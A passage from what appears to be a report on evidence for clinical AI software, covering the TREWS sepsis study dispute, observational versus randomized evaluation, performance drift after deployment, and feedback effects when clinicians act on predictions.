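In the worked case, RR is 20 ÷ 11.7, or 1.71, and the E-value is 2.8. Severity caused the whole false benefit even though its ratio with late response is below 2.8. It is 2.25 times as common among patients with a late response (75% against 33%) and multiplies the risk of death by five. A stronger link with death can make up for a weaker link with late response. Two ratios a and b can together produce a false risk ratio of up to a × b ÷ (a + b − 1), which here is 1.8, enough to account for the 1.71.

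No E-value is high enough to be safe in every study. An E-value is useful only alongside a judgement about how strong the unmeasured confounders are likely to be, and it doesn't account for other errors, such as missing outcomes.

### The TREWS study

The best-known claim that a machine-learning alarm saves lives comes from a study of this kind. In *Nature Medicine* in 2022, Roy Adams, Katharine Henry, Suchi Saria and colleagues reported patients' outcomes with the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins researchers developed to detect sepsis. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. According to the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the analysis covered the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics.

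The researchers compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. After adjustment for patients' characteristics and severity, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of about 19%. Because TREWS was in use for both groups, the study measured an association with prompt confirmation, and readers can only infer the effect of installing the system.

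#### The objection

Doctors may confirm alerts promptly in the cases that are easiest to recognise. A doctor who already suspects sepsis can confirm the alert quickly and would give antibiotics without it. If the patient is frail or has several illnesses, the doctor may take longer to confirm the alert and start treatment, and the patient is also more likely to die. Cases that are easy to recognise can still be severe. In the TREWS data, 75% of patients with prompt confirmation had a raised lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, compared with 61% of the others. A raised lactate usually suggests worse illness, but it also makes sepsis easier to recognise.

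Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, tested the idea with a negative control. They took emergency department records from two health systems and replaced the alert with coin flips, so it fired at random moments. They then assigned 60% of patients who already had a lactate result above 1 mmol/L to a "study arm" and everyone else to a control arm. Mortality was 3.3% in the study arm and 6.4% in the control arm in the first system, and 3.6% and 5.1% in the second. The odds of death were still higher in the control arms after they adjusted for age, severity scores and lactate level. The difference disappeared only when they adjusted for whether a lactate result existed. A random alert could not have reduced deaths, so the apparent benefit came from how they had assigned patients to the arms.

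#### The reply

The experiment shows that a bias of this kind could produce the result, but the size of the bias in the TREWS study depends on how clinicians behaved. Adams, Henry and Saria (2022) replied in *Addressing the ‘coin flip model’ and the role of ‘process of care’* that Nemati and colleagues had made their simulated clinicians extremely dependent on lactate. In the real data, doctors had ordered a lactate test before the alert for 74% of patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly and 65% of the others, a much smaller gap than in the simulation. The gap was wider for blood cultures, at 70% and 51%.

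Adams and colleagues then repeated their analysis, also adjusting for earlier orders for lactate tests, cultures and fluids, the time since each order, the time of day, the flow of admissions and the number of recent alerts. The reduction in deaths shrank from 3.3 to 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.5) and remained statistically significant.

The reply rebuts the claim that the whole result must be an artefact, but it does not settle the size of the effect. Adjusting for orders, a crude indicator of what a doctor suspects, reduced the estimate by about a sixth. The new relative reduction, 15%, has an E-value of about 1.6, and the end of its confidence interval nearest to no effect has an E-value of 1.3. Patients without an earlier culture order were 1.6 times as common in the late group as in the prompt group. The analysis adjusted for that difference, but an unrecorded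 factor could plausibly differ by as much. Prompt antibiotics help patients with sepsis, so some benefit is likely, but it may well be smaller than 2.7 percentage points.

Both sides had commercial interests. Saria founded Bayesian Health, which sells the system, and Nemati and Shashikumar co-founded the company Healcisio. Nemati's group later reported lower mortality after its own sepsis alert was introduced. That study, by Boussina and colleagues, compared periods before and after the introduction and wasn't randomized either.

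#### What has happened since

Later accounts have tended to drop the qualifications. Cleveland Clinic (2025), which has invested in Bayesian Health, announced that accurate detection and high adoption "led to" an 18% relative reduction in mortality. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a comment published in October 2026, calls the study a trial that showed reduced mortality. In MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026), a chief medical officer at the Californian hospital group MemorialCare reports mortality 3.6 points lower when clinicians engage with the company's alerts. This is the same comparison as in the TREWS study, between alerts that clinicians engaged with and alerts they didn't, and the article mentions no adjustment.

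The FDA (2026) cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis device on 30 April 2026. The trade site Medical Device Network credits the clearance to the *Nature Medicine* study, but the public summary doesn't mention that study or report any patient outcomes. The summary relies on a separate accuracy test covering 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. The device flagged 79.4% of encounters with sepsis within 24 hours of onset and left 89.5% of the others unflagged, and 11.7% of individual flags were correct. The company had aimed for a confidence interval entirely above 80% for the first figure, but the interval ran from 74.2% to 84.6%. The FDA still accepted the device on its overall performance. Because the device went through the 510(k) route, the FDA did not have to decide whether the alarm saves lives.

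Evidence on other sepsis alarms gives modest support to the idea that they can help. The 2026 review covers four sepsis studies, two of them randomized. In one randomized trial, at a Thai hospital, 68.4% of patients received antibiotics within an hour with the alert and 60.1% without it. In the other, with 598 patients, an alert combined with a message to a pharmacist shortened the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours and added 1.6 days alive and out of hospital over four weeks. The reported effects on mortality came from the two studies without randomization, one of which was TREWS.

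The scoping review also includes two randomized studies with conflicting results. Shimabukuro and colleagues found lower mortality, while Scott and colleagues found no material effect on sepsis outcomes. A 2024 meta-analysis, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. Pooling studies narrows the margin of error but does not remove any bias they share.

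### How often observational studies match randomized ones

The TREWS dispute would be easier to judge if researchers knew how often careful observational studies get the right answer. They have a rough idea for drug studies. In 2023, Wang, Schneeweiss and the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative published emulations of 32 randomized drug trials, using three US insurance claims databases. They copied each trial's population, treatments, outcomes and timing as closely as the claims allowed, and used propensity scores to match patients who were starting each drug. The correlation between the trial results and the emulated ones was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the researchers could copy closely and 0.53 for the other 16, although they made that split after seeing the results.

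*Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, a follow-up analysis, found that three differences between the trials and their emulations explained most of the disagreement in results. Some treatments began in hospital, where claims don't record them. Some trials made patients stop their existing medicines at the start, which doctors seldom do in practice. Some drugs took effect only after ordinary patients had stopped taking them. Much of the gap therefore came from failures to copy the trial, which is encouraging for observational research in general, but less so where the data can't support a close copy.

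The 32 trials were a favourable sample, since the researchers chose ones that claims data might reproduce. A broader meta-analysis from May 2026, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, covered 106 pairs of studies and found only moderate agreement. Agreement was better when the emulation matched the trial's patients and outcomes more closely and when it linked several data sources. An older comparison, *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, brought together 29 reviews. Observational and randomized results were close on average, but 43.2% of the comparisons showed differences that the researchers classed as extreme, so a regulator deciding about one product can't rely on the average.

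As far as is known, devices have no benchmark on this scale, and software seems to lack one too. Part of the reason, given in *Evaluating cardiovascular devices using observational analyses*, is that randomized data on such devices are often limited, so there is little to check the observational studies against. The record for drugs probably overstates how well such studies would work for software. A pharmacy claim shows that a patient collected a drug on a given day, and a study can compare two drugs that doctors prescribe for the same condition. An alert has no such alternative to compare it with, and what the patient receives is a busy clinician's reaction to it, which depends on how ill the patient looks.

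### Randomizing inside routine care

Randomization removes confounding, even by unknown factors, because chance determines who gets the software. When the software runs inside the health record, a trial can avoid much of the cost of recruiting and following patients, which is the traditional objection to randomizing. The record system can identify eligible patients, randomly assign them to have an alert shown or hidden, and later supply their outcomes. The result is still real-world evidence, though the study may need an investigational device exemption because researchers control who gets the alert.

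Hiding alerts in one group lets researchers compare the same kind of patient with and without them. The SCREEN trial, as Critical Care Reviews describes it, compared visible sepsis alerts on hospital wards with silent ones that ran in the background. Arabi and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in December 2024 that, among about 60,000 patients in Saudi Arabia, visible alerts reduced deaths in hospital within 90 days by 15% in relative terms (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). The alerts used qSOFA, a simple score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, with no machine learning. The trial is good evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives, but it does not show that TREWS or any other particular program does.

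The PRECISE trial at Emory Healthcare randomizes the use of a machine-learning algorithm to guide the choice of intravenous fluid for sepsis. *Development to implementation to evaluation* (Morrison, Overley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the trial was built into Epic's record software with standard tools. The software checks whether a patient qualifies, the algorithm assigns the patient to a subgroup in real time, and the software then randomizes the patient. An alert can propose an alternative to the fluid the doctor has ordered. The trial began in June 2024 in six emergency departments and 17 intensive care units across six hospitals. The paper does not include the results, which are to be reported later.

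If the hospital in the worked example randomized individual patients, a nurse who had learned from the alarm to look for early signs might do the same for patients whose alarms stayed hidden, which would make the alarm look less useful than it is. Randomizing whole wards reduces this problem, but patients on the same ward resemble each other, so each one adds less information.

The trial would also need many patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 15% to 12%, the hospital would need about 2,030 flagged ill patients in each group, or roughly 50,800 patients in all. At 20,000 patients a year, that would take about two and a half years. If the program's maker retrained it every month, the trial would have tested some 30 versions by the end. Randomizing wards could double the number of patients needed. The Thai trial, with 574 sepsis patients, could reliably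 have detected only a cut of about half in the death rate, which is why its main finding concerns antibiotic timing.

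## How performance changes after deployment

A trial measures software on the patients who took part, with the equipment and treatments in use at the time. After deployment, hospitals buy new scanners, doctors adopt new treatments and the mix of patients changes. Locked software keeps giving the same output for the same input, but its sensitivity and positive predictive value also depend on these conditions and can fall as they change. Drift is a change over time in the patients, the inputs or their relation to outcomes that alters the software's performance.

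### Inputs, prevalence and the relation between them

Let X be everything the software reads about a patient, such as vital signs, blood results or the pixels of a scan. Let Y be 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. P(X) describes how often each set of inputs occurs, P(Y) is how common the illness is, and P(Y|X) is how likely a patient with given inputs is to be ill. A program that predicts risk is in effect an estimate of P(Y|X), made from past patients and fixed at release.

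Input drift, or covariate shift, is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. If the hospital in the worked example opened a ward for very old patients, its program would start to assess many more of them. An 88-year-old with given readings would have the same true risk as before, but the program's estimate might be poor because its training data included few patients that old.

The standard example of changing data in radiology is a new scanner. It produces a different image of the same body, so P(X) changes. P(Y|X) may also change, because a patch of a given brightness may no longer mean the same thing. Updates to an imaging machine's software can have a similar effect. *The impact of updated imaging software* reports on one such update, to an ultrasound technique that measures the stiffness of breast lumps. Some of the machine-learning models tested performed well with the new software,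 and others did not.

Prevalence shift is a change in the proportion of patients who are ill, P(Y), while the distribution of features within the ill and healthy groups, P(X|Y), stays the same. It happens when a hospital starts using a program in a healthier population, for example when it extends an alarm developed for emergency admissions to patients coming in for planned operations.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same readings imply a different risk. A new treatment can cause it. Suppose a program correctly estimates that patients with pneumonia have a 30% risk of getting worse and patients with heart failure have a 20% risk. If a better drug cuts the true risk in pneumonia to 10%, the program will still rank the pneumonia patients above the heart failure patients.

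A new coding rule can create apparent concept drift even when the program and the kind of patients stay the same. In the earlier comparison of two definitions of illness, requiring two diagnosis codes instead of one lowered the program's positive predictive value from 47% to 35%. A hospital that switched rules on 1 January would see this drop overnight.

The three kinds of change overlap. By Bayes' theorem, P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) × P(Y) ÷ P(X), so when an illness becomes rarer and P(X|Y) stays the same, the probability of illness falls for patients with any given readings. Each definition therefore has to state what stays constant. A hospital can check for changes in its inputs the same day, but it can check for the other two kinds only after it learns which patients were ill.

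### When the illness becomes rarer

Prevalence shift is the easiest kind to calculate. If p is the share of patients who are ill:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Suppose that only 2% of the hospital's patients are ill, instead of 10%, and that the program still flags 80% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones.

| Per 1,000 patients | 10% ill | 2% ill |
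| --- | --- | --- |
| Ill | 100 | 20 |
| Ill and flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Healthy and flagged | 90 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 14% |
| Share of unflagged patients who are ill | 2.4% | 0.5% |

A nurse who used to find an ill patient at almost every second alarm now finds one at about every seventh. The nurse will reasonably conclude that the alarm has got worse, although the program is no worse at telling ill patients from healthy ones, and patients without an alarm are now less likely to be ill.

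The AUROC does not change in this example because it depends on how scores are spread among the ill and among the healthy, not on the size of the two groups. But calibration fails badly because the odds of illness in the whole population have fallen from 1:9 to 1:49, a factor of about 5.4. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has predicted odds of 0.25. Dividing by 5.4 gives true odds of about 0.046, or a risk of 4.4%.

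If the hospital knew the new prevalence, it could correct the predicted risks by dividing all the odds by 5.4, which would not change how the program ranks patients. But if the alarm threshold stayed at a 20% risk, the alarm would sound only for patients whom the uncorrected program put at 58% or more. The program would then give fewer false alarms but miss more ill patients.

When prevalence changes, other characteristics of the patients usually change too. A healthier population may have milder cases, which are harder to catch, or fewer patients with other illnesses that cause the program to make errors. Among the hospitals that ran the first version of Epic's sepsis model, for instance, the AUROC was highest where sepsis was rarest. The calculation above shows only the effect of prevalence, so a hospital should not use it to predict performance in a very different group of patients.

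### Studies over several years

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Sharon Davis and colleagues built seven models to predict which hospital patients would develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. They built the models from 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them on admissions from each of the next nine years. All seven continued to rank patients about as well as before but increasingly overestimated the risk. No clinician had acted on the predictions, so the models could not have changed the outcomes.

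The overestimates grew as kidney injury became rarer, which suggests prevalence shift. Differences between the types of model were associated with concept drift, meaning changes in how strongly individual inputs predicted the injury. The overestimate kept growing in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network. Davis (2017) also studied models of death within 30 days of admission in the thesis *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* and found a similar pattern. But one form of regression, which limits the weight of each input, drifted about as little as the random forest. The more flexible methods also drifted, and Davis recommends routine checks for all the models.

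The largest recent study, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025), also comes from the VA. It examined the Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score, which the VA uses to find primary care patients at high risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. The researchers had 27.8 million yearly observations on 7.2 million veterans and applied the same formula to every year. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, the share who were hospitalized or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% for 2016 scores to 14.3% for 2020 scores. By the end of the study period, there were about 18,300 more false positives a year.

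Almost all of that fall in positive predictive value came from the outcome becoming rarer. Its prevalence dropped from 3.8% to 3.0%, while the score still flagged about 48% of the patients who had it. Because the VA flags a fixed tenth of patients, the positive predictive value equals sensitivity times prevalence divided by 10%. With sensitivity constant at 48.4%, the fall in prevalence alone would have lowered it from 18.2% to 14.4%. The AUROC also held steady, so the score still ranked veterans about as well as in 2016, although the risks it gave to the highest-risk patients no longer matched their outcomes.

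Kolla and colleagues link the change mainly to the COVID-19 pandemic, when clinics moved appointments to the telephone and people stayed away from hospitals. The pandemic probably explains part of it, but most of the fall in the outcome appeared in the 90 days up to March 2020, and the first American lockdowns came in the middle of that month. Something else may have contributed, such as a change in how the records captured admissions. Rebuilding the model without the 19 inputs that had shifted most did not reduce the drift.

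The study also shows how drift spreads to figures that depend on the software. The VA tracks what share of its high-risk patients receive a palliative care visit, and this hardly moved, from 2.9% for 2018 scores to 2.8% for 2020 scores. Among the high-risk patients who received a visit, however, the share who neither died nor went into hospital within the 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. A manager who watched only the headline figure would have missed that it now described a different group of people. (Some of those visits may also have kept people out of hospital.)

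### New machines, old thresholds

Software can still rank cases accurately after many years even when its threshold for flagging them is badly out of date. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammogram-reading software in the UK screening programme. On mammograms mostly from 2015 and 2016, it would have recalled 6.5% of women for further tests, compared with 5.5% for the first human reader. The researchers then used a threshold set on the older data to run the software silently on 9,266 women at two London screening services from late 2023 to early 2024.

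The AUROC was 0.98 in both periods, although the later figure is based on only 73 cancers. But the software would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the human first readers. After about two weeks the researchers reset the threshold, and the software's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%.

Kelly and colleagues suggest three causes: the services had newer machines, the human readers had become more selective, and the mix of women differed. The older data support the first cause. Among mammograms from one manufacturer, the software recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the newer model and 6.3% of those imaged on the older one. At those rates, a screening service that switched from the older model to the newer one would have 46 more recalls for every 1,000 women, with no change to the AI software.

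Inputs can also drift without visibly affecting performance. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a program that looks for 14 kinds of abnormality, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and during the COVID-19 pandemic at a group of hospitals in Mississauga, Canada. When the first wave arrived, a statistical comparison of the images and outputs detected the change after some delay, but the program's average AUROC stayed about the same.

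This is only partly reassuring, because an average over 14 abnormalities can hide a fall in one of them. When Kore and colleagues artificially raised the share of patients from one hospital site, the average scores moved by less than 3%, but the scores for single abnormalities changed more. A steady AUROC for familiar findings also does not show that a program can handle a disease that emerged after it was trained. Kore and colleagues give the example of software that sorts X-rays into normal and abnormal and labels the new disease normal.

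### Missing and late data

The strongest evidence that the performance of live software can decline within a couple of years comes from *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026), a study of four AI systems at one large healthcare organization. Nobody changed the models, thresholds or intended uses during the 18 to 24 months of follow-up. Kopanitsa measured calibration by its slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread out as widely as the true ones. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

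| Software | AUROC before launch | Months 0–5 | Month 6 onward | Slope before launch | Months 0–5 | Month 6 onward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis risk | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Risk of a bad outcome, from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

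In the first three systems, calibration worsened well before ranking did. The scan-based system is the exception. Its AUROC fell the most, and its calibration slope fell less than those of the two hospital alarms.

Changes in prevalence explain little of the decline here, unlike in the VA studies. The share of ward patients who needed intensive care stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, and changes in patients' demographics were only weakly associated with the decline. Missing inputs and late data were much more strongly associated with it. Laboratory results were often still pending when the program ran, and nurses had not yet entered the latest vital signs. A program that fills these gaps with typical values will underestimate how ill a very sick patient is.

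The study found associations and can't show that late data caused the decline. Kopanitsa does not name the products, so nobody else can check them. Staff were also using the outputs, which may have changed some of the outcomes. The result is still plausible, and it is useful because it suggests that a hospital could make its software perform worse by reorganizing its laboratory, without anyone connecting the two.

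In the extreme case, a program stops receiving inputs. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes an example at the Mayo Clinic, which uses 17 of its own radiology programs. Weekly runs of one program, which maps nerve pathways in the brain, fell to zero because someone had changed the description attached to a type of scan, and the system that sends scans to the program no longer recognized it. Measuring accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because there were no outputs to measure.

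### Software that held steady

Performance often declines after deployment, but not always. The CAN score showed no significant drift on any measure between 2016 and 2018, before the pandemic. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study of 1.83 million hospital discharge records from Maryland in which models predicting death in hospital remained effective for more than a year.

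*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reports no significant change in AUROC over the years for models of delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two hospitals. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis, but not enough to matter when the researchers weighed the ill patients found against the false alarms. Poor calibration does the most harm when clinicians read the risk as a number or when it moves predictions across a decision threshold, so a modest shift far from the threshold may change no decisions.

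Vela and colleagues found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of a model and a dataset, a result often cited to argue that all models decay. The combinations came from several fields, and *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI for examining tissue samples, points out that the figure does not estimate how many pathology tools will degrade. The studies of medical software described here are also too few and too different to give such an estimate. Researchers may be more inclined to publish a decline than stable performance, and many of the models they follow were never on the market.

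### Drift and failure to transfer

Software often performs worse at a hospital than in its maker's study, and observers tend to call this drift as well. Kore and colleagues use "data drift" only for a change in the same setting over time, and treat a model's performance in a different place as a question of generalizability. A failure to generalize is present from the first day of use, because the new hospital's patients, scanners or practices already differed from those in the study.

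Most of the recent evidence on authorized devices is about whether their performance carries over to new settings. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI* (2026) evaluated two FDA-cleared programs from the company Aidoc at 17 facilities. One detects blood clots in the lungs on scans ordered to check for them, and the other detects unsuspected clots on scans ordered for other reasons. Sensitivity was 86.8% for the first and 73.5% for the second. Both sensitivities were lower than those in Aidoc's FDA submissions, and both specificities were higher.

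A stricter threshold would also produce this pattern of more missed clots and fewer false alarms, so the programs may still rank scans as well as they did in the company's tests. According to the study, its results and the FDA figures are not directly comparable. A 2025 meta-analysis cited in the study found a smaller gap in sensitivity for FDA-approved clot detectors, from 91% in internal tests to 89% in external ones, and a larger fall in specificity, from 94% to 88%.

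Programs that detect bleeding in the skull show a similar gap. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, found that the sensitivity of commercial systems was 7.7 percentage points lower in clinical use than in validation studies. Sensitivity for epidural bleeds, which collect between the skull and the brain's outer covering, was 13.4 points lower.

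The hospital in the worked example can easily confuse the two problems. Suppose the maker's study reported a sensitivity of 88%, and the hospital measured 80% in its first year and 78% in its second. An analyst who compares the second year with the maker's study will report a decline of ten points, but sensitivity at the hospital was already eight points below the study's figure in the first year. With 100 ill patients a year, the further two-point drop could easily be chance.

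Pooled data can make performance appear to drift when it has not. If a program has a sensitivity of 80% at the ten hospitals that bought it first and 60% at ten similar hospitals that join a year later, the maker's combined figure falls from 80% to 70%, though sensitivity has not changed at any hospital. Comparing each hospital with its own earlier results avoids this problem, but is possible only if somebody measured performance there at the beginning. Kelly and colleagues could make this comparison because they had older mammograms from the same two London services. Kopanitsa's figures from before launch come from validation data, so part of the early drop may be a failure to transfer to live records, whereas the further fall after the sixth month looks like real drift.

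Failure to transfer and drift need different remedies. A hospital can find a failure to transfer by testing the software on its own recent records before switching it on, but no test before launch will find drift, because drift develops afterward.

### What drift does to an authorization

The evidence behind an authorization describes how the software performed in certain places during a certain period. The authorization allows the software to be sold for use in the whole intended-use population for years afterwards, and it does not expire when the data get old.

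The timeliness factor in the 2025 guidance addresses part of the problem. The FDA asks sponsors to consider changes in care and diagnostic criteria, the health of the population, and the prevailing strain of a germ. If the data source is still growing during the study, sponsors should state in the protocol when the data will be updated and justify their reporting schedule. These checks help show whether evidence is out of date when the FDA reviews it, but not how long it will stay current.

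The data supporting medical software can already be old when the software is deployed. CLEWICU's 2024 clearance, which predates the current guidance, rested partly on admissions from 2001 to 2012. Nothing suggests that the software performs badly as a result. But an eight-year gap made the threshold of Google's mammography software unusable without adjustment, and its AUROC would not have revealed the problem.

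How far drift undermines an authorization also depends on what the sponsor claimed. If the sponsor claimed a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, a fall in prevalence from 10% to 2% leaves the claim true, even though only one alarm in seven is now correct. The device still works as authorized, but a nurse could reasonably call it a nuisance. Concept drift, by contrast, can make the claimed figures wrong.

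A 510(k) clearance is based on equivalence to another device, and drift can end that equivalence. Two programs may perform equally well on scans from 2018, but a new type of scanner may later make only one of them less accurate. The clearance still stands because the FDA compared them on the older scans.

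## When acting on the software's output changes the outcomes

A program's measured performance can change with new scanners or when an illness becomes rarer. It can also change because staff act on the program's output, which alters what happens to patients. The resulting change in recorded outcomes is called a feedback effect. It can make a useful program look worse than it is and a harmful one look better.

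### How a prevented event becomes a false alarm

Suppose the program in the worked example predicts septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure, and that 100 of the 1,000 patients would go into shock under usual care. The program flags 80 of them, along with 90 patients who would not. Staff treat all 170 flagged patients, and the treatment prevents shock in 40 of the 80. In the records, those 40 patients look the same as the 90 whom the program flagged by mistake.

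| | Staff ignore the alarm | Staff treat flagged patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, shock | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged, no shock | 90 | 130 |
| Not flagged, shock | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged, no shock | 810 | 810 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Specificity | 90% | 86% |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 24% |

The program is as good as before at identifying patients at risk, and it has helped 40 people. If the treatment prevented 90% of the cases, measured sensitivity would fall to 29% and the positive predictive value to 5%. A regulator who compared two products on these figures alone would prefer the one whose alarms were ignored. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh wrote in 2019 in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* that the better a model and the treatment it prompts are at improving outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade.

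The effect depends on what the software predicts. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, distinguish diagnostic models, which judge a patient's present state, from prognostic models, which predict a later one. Treatment can't undo a bleed that was already on the scan, so this error doesn't affect a program that detects bleeding. A sepsis alarm may be either kind, depending on its target. According to *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), the TREWS sepsis program estimates the chance of septic shock if the patient receives only standard care. Once staff give extra treatment because of the alert, nobody can observe what would have happened under standard care.

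Preventing half the events is a generous assumption. In the SCREEN trial, visible sepsis alerts reduced deaths by 15%. If the hospital's alarm prevented 15% of the events among flagged patients, measured sensitivity would be 77% and the positive predictive value 40%. An analyst could easily attribute a drop of that size to drift.

The event rate among unflagged patients can help distinguish the feedback effect from a fall in prevalence. Feedback leaves that rate unchanged, at 2.4% in the example, whereas a fall in prevalence lowers it. When the positive predictive value of the VA's CAN score fell, the event rate among the patients it didn't flag also fell, from about 2.2% to 1.7%, so feedback can't be the main explanation. This test fails if staff neglect unflagged patients to attend to flagged ones, or if a new treatment for high-risk patients arrives at the same time.

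Direct measurements of this feedback in hospitals are scarce, because separating it from other changes requires knowing what would have happened without the software. In Kopanitsa's study of four live systems, high predicted risks became too high and low ones became too low. Successful treatment would explain the first change but not the second.

### Retraining on the altered records

The usual response to falling performance is to retrain the model on recent records, but this can do more harm than leaving it alone. Suppose the 170 flagged patients have similar readings, the alarm sounds at a predicted risk of 30%, and the maker retrains the model every year on only the previous year's records.

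| Year | Predicted risk | Alarm | Cases of shock among the 170 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 47% | Sounds | 40 |
| 2 | 24% | Silent | 80 |
| 3 | 47% | Sounds | 40 |

After the first year, such patients appear from the records to have a 24% risk, so the retrained program no longer flags them. Staff stop the extra treatment, the shocks return, and after the next retraining the program flags these patients again. If the maker instead added each year's records to one year of records from before release, the estimate would fall to 35%, then 31%, then 29%, and the program would stop flagging them after three years.

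Repeated retraining doesn't always make a model's predictions swing back and forth. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues founded the study of "performative prediction", meaning predictions that change what they predict. They defined a performatively stable model as one whose predictions match the outcomes that follow from acting on them, and worked out when repeated retraining converges on such a model. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, explain why a hospital might not want one. Suppose a patient's risk is 50% untreated and 10% with full treatment, and doctors treat more intensively when the score is higher. The score could settle at 30%, leading doctors to give partial treatment that leaves the risk at 30%. Checking predictions against outcomes would show no error, although full treatment could have cut the risk to 10%.

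*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can be well calibrated on the outcomes it shapes and still predict them with the largest error of any available model. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens in medicine.

Vaid and colleagues simulated the effect with records from 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They trained a model to predict death, assumed that some of its correct alerts saved the patient, changed those records from death to survival, and retrained the model. They kept sensitivity at 90%. When only 5% of correct alerts saved a patient, one retraining on the Boston data cut specificity from 44% to 27% and the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. Performance then levelled off, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk.

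That drop is surprisingly large for so small a change, and another assumption probably explains part of it. To represent neglect, the simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly judged safe. These deaths are nearly impossible to predict from the readings, so a model that must still catch 90% of all deaths has to flag many more people. The published version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), reports that specificity fell by between 9% and 39% after one retraining, depending on the assumptions.

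One program's success can also distort the data used to train another. In the New York data, 404 of 1,074 deaths used for training followed an acute kidney injury. When the researchers assumed that a kidney alarm was already in use and prevented half of the injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the records. A mortality model trained on the altered records lost about 15% of its specificity. A maker who trains on a hospital's records therefore needs to know which other programs were running there.

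### Predictions that confirm themselves

In the examples so far, staff give more treatment to patients at high risk. In other settings, doctors withhold scarce or burdensome treatment from patients with a poor outlook, so predicting a poor outcome can cause it.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy near the end of life. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only patients with a good outlook, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

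A hypothetical example shows why the centre might not notice. Suppose it has 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. When it gave them all radiotherapy, 60 of those with slow tumours and 40 of those with fast ones survived six months. If it stops treating the patients with fast tumours, only 20 of them survive. Twenty more people die, but the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because growth rate now separates survivors from the dead more sharply.

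Whether a change in AUROC after release means benefit or harm therefore depends on how doctors treated patients before and how they use the predictions now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out the four combinations:

| Before release | After release | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone treated | Only patients with a good outlook treated | Harm | Benefit |
| No one treated | Only patients with a good outlook treated | Benefit | Harm |
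| Everyone treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Benefit | Harm |
| No one treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Harm | Benefit |

Only one group's treatment changes in each row, so a wider gap between the groups shows whether that group did better or worse. The proof assumes a single yes-or-no feature, a uniform earlier policy and an unchanged mix of patients, conditions that real hospitals seldom meet. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for looking back at software that a hospital adopted without a proper trial.

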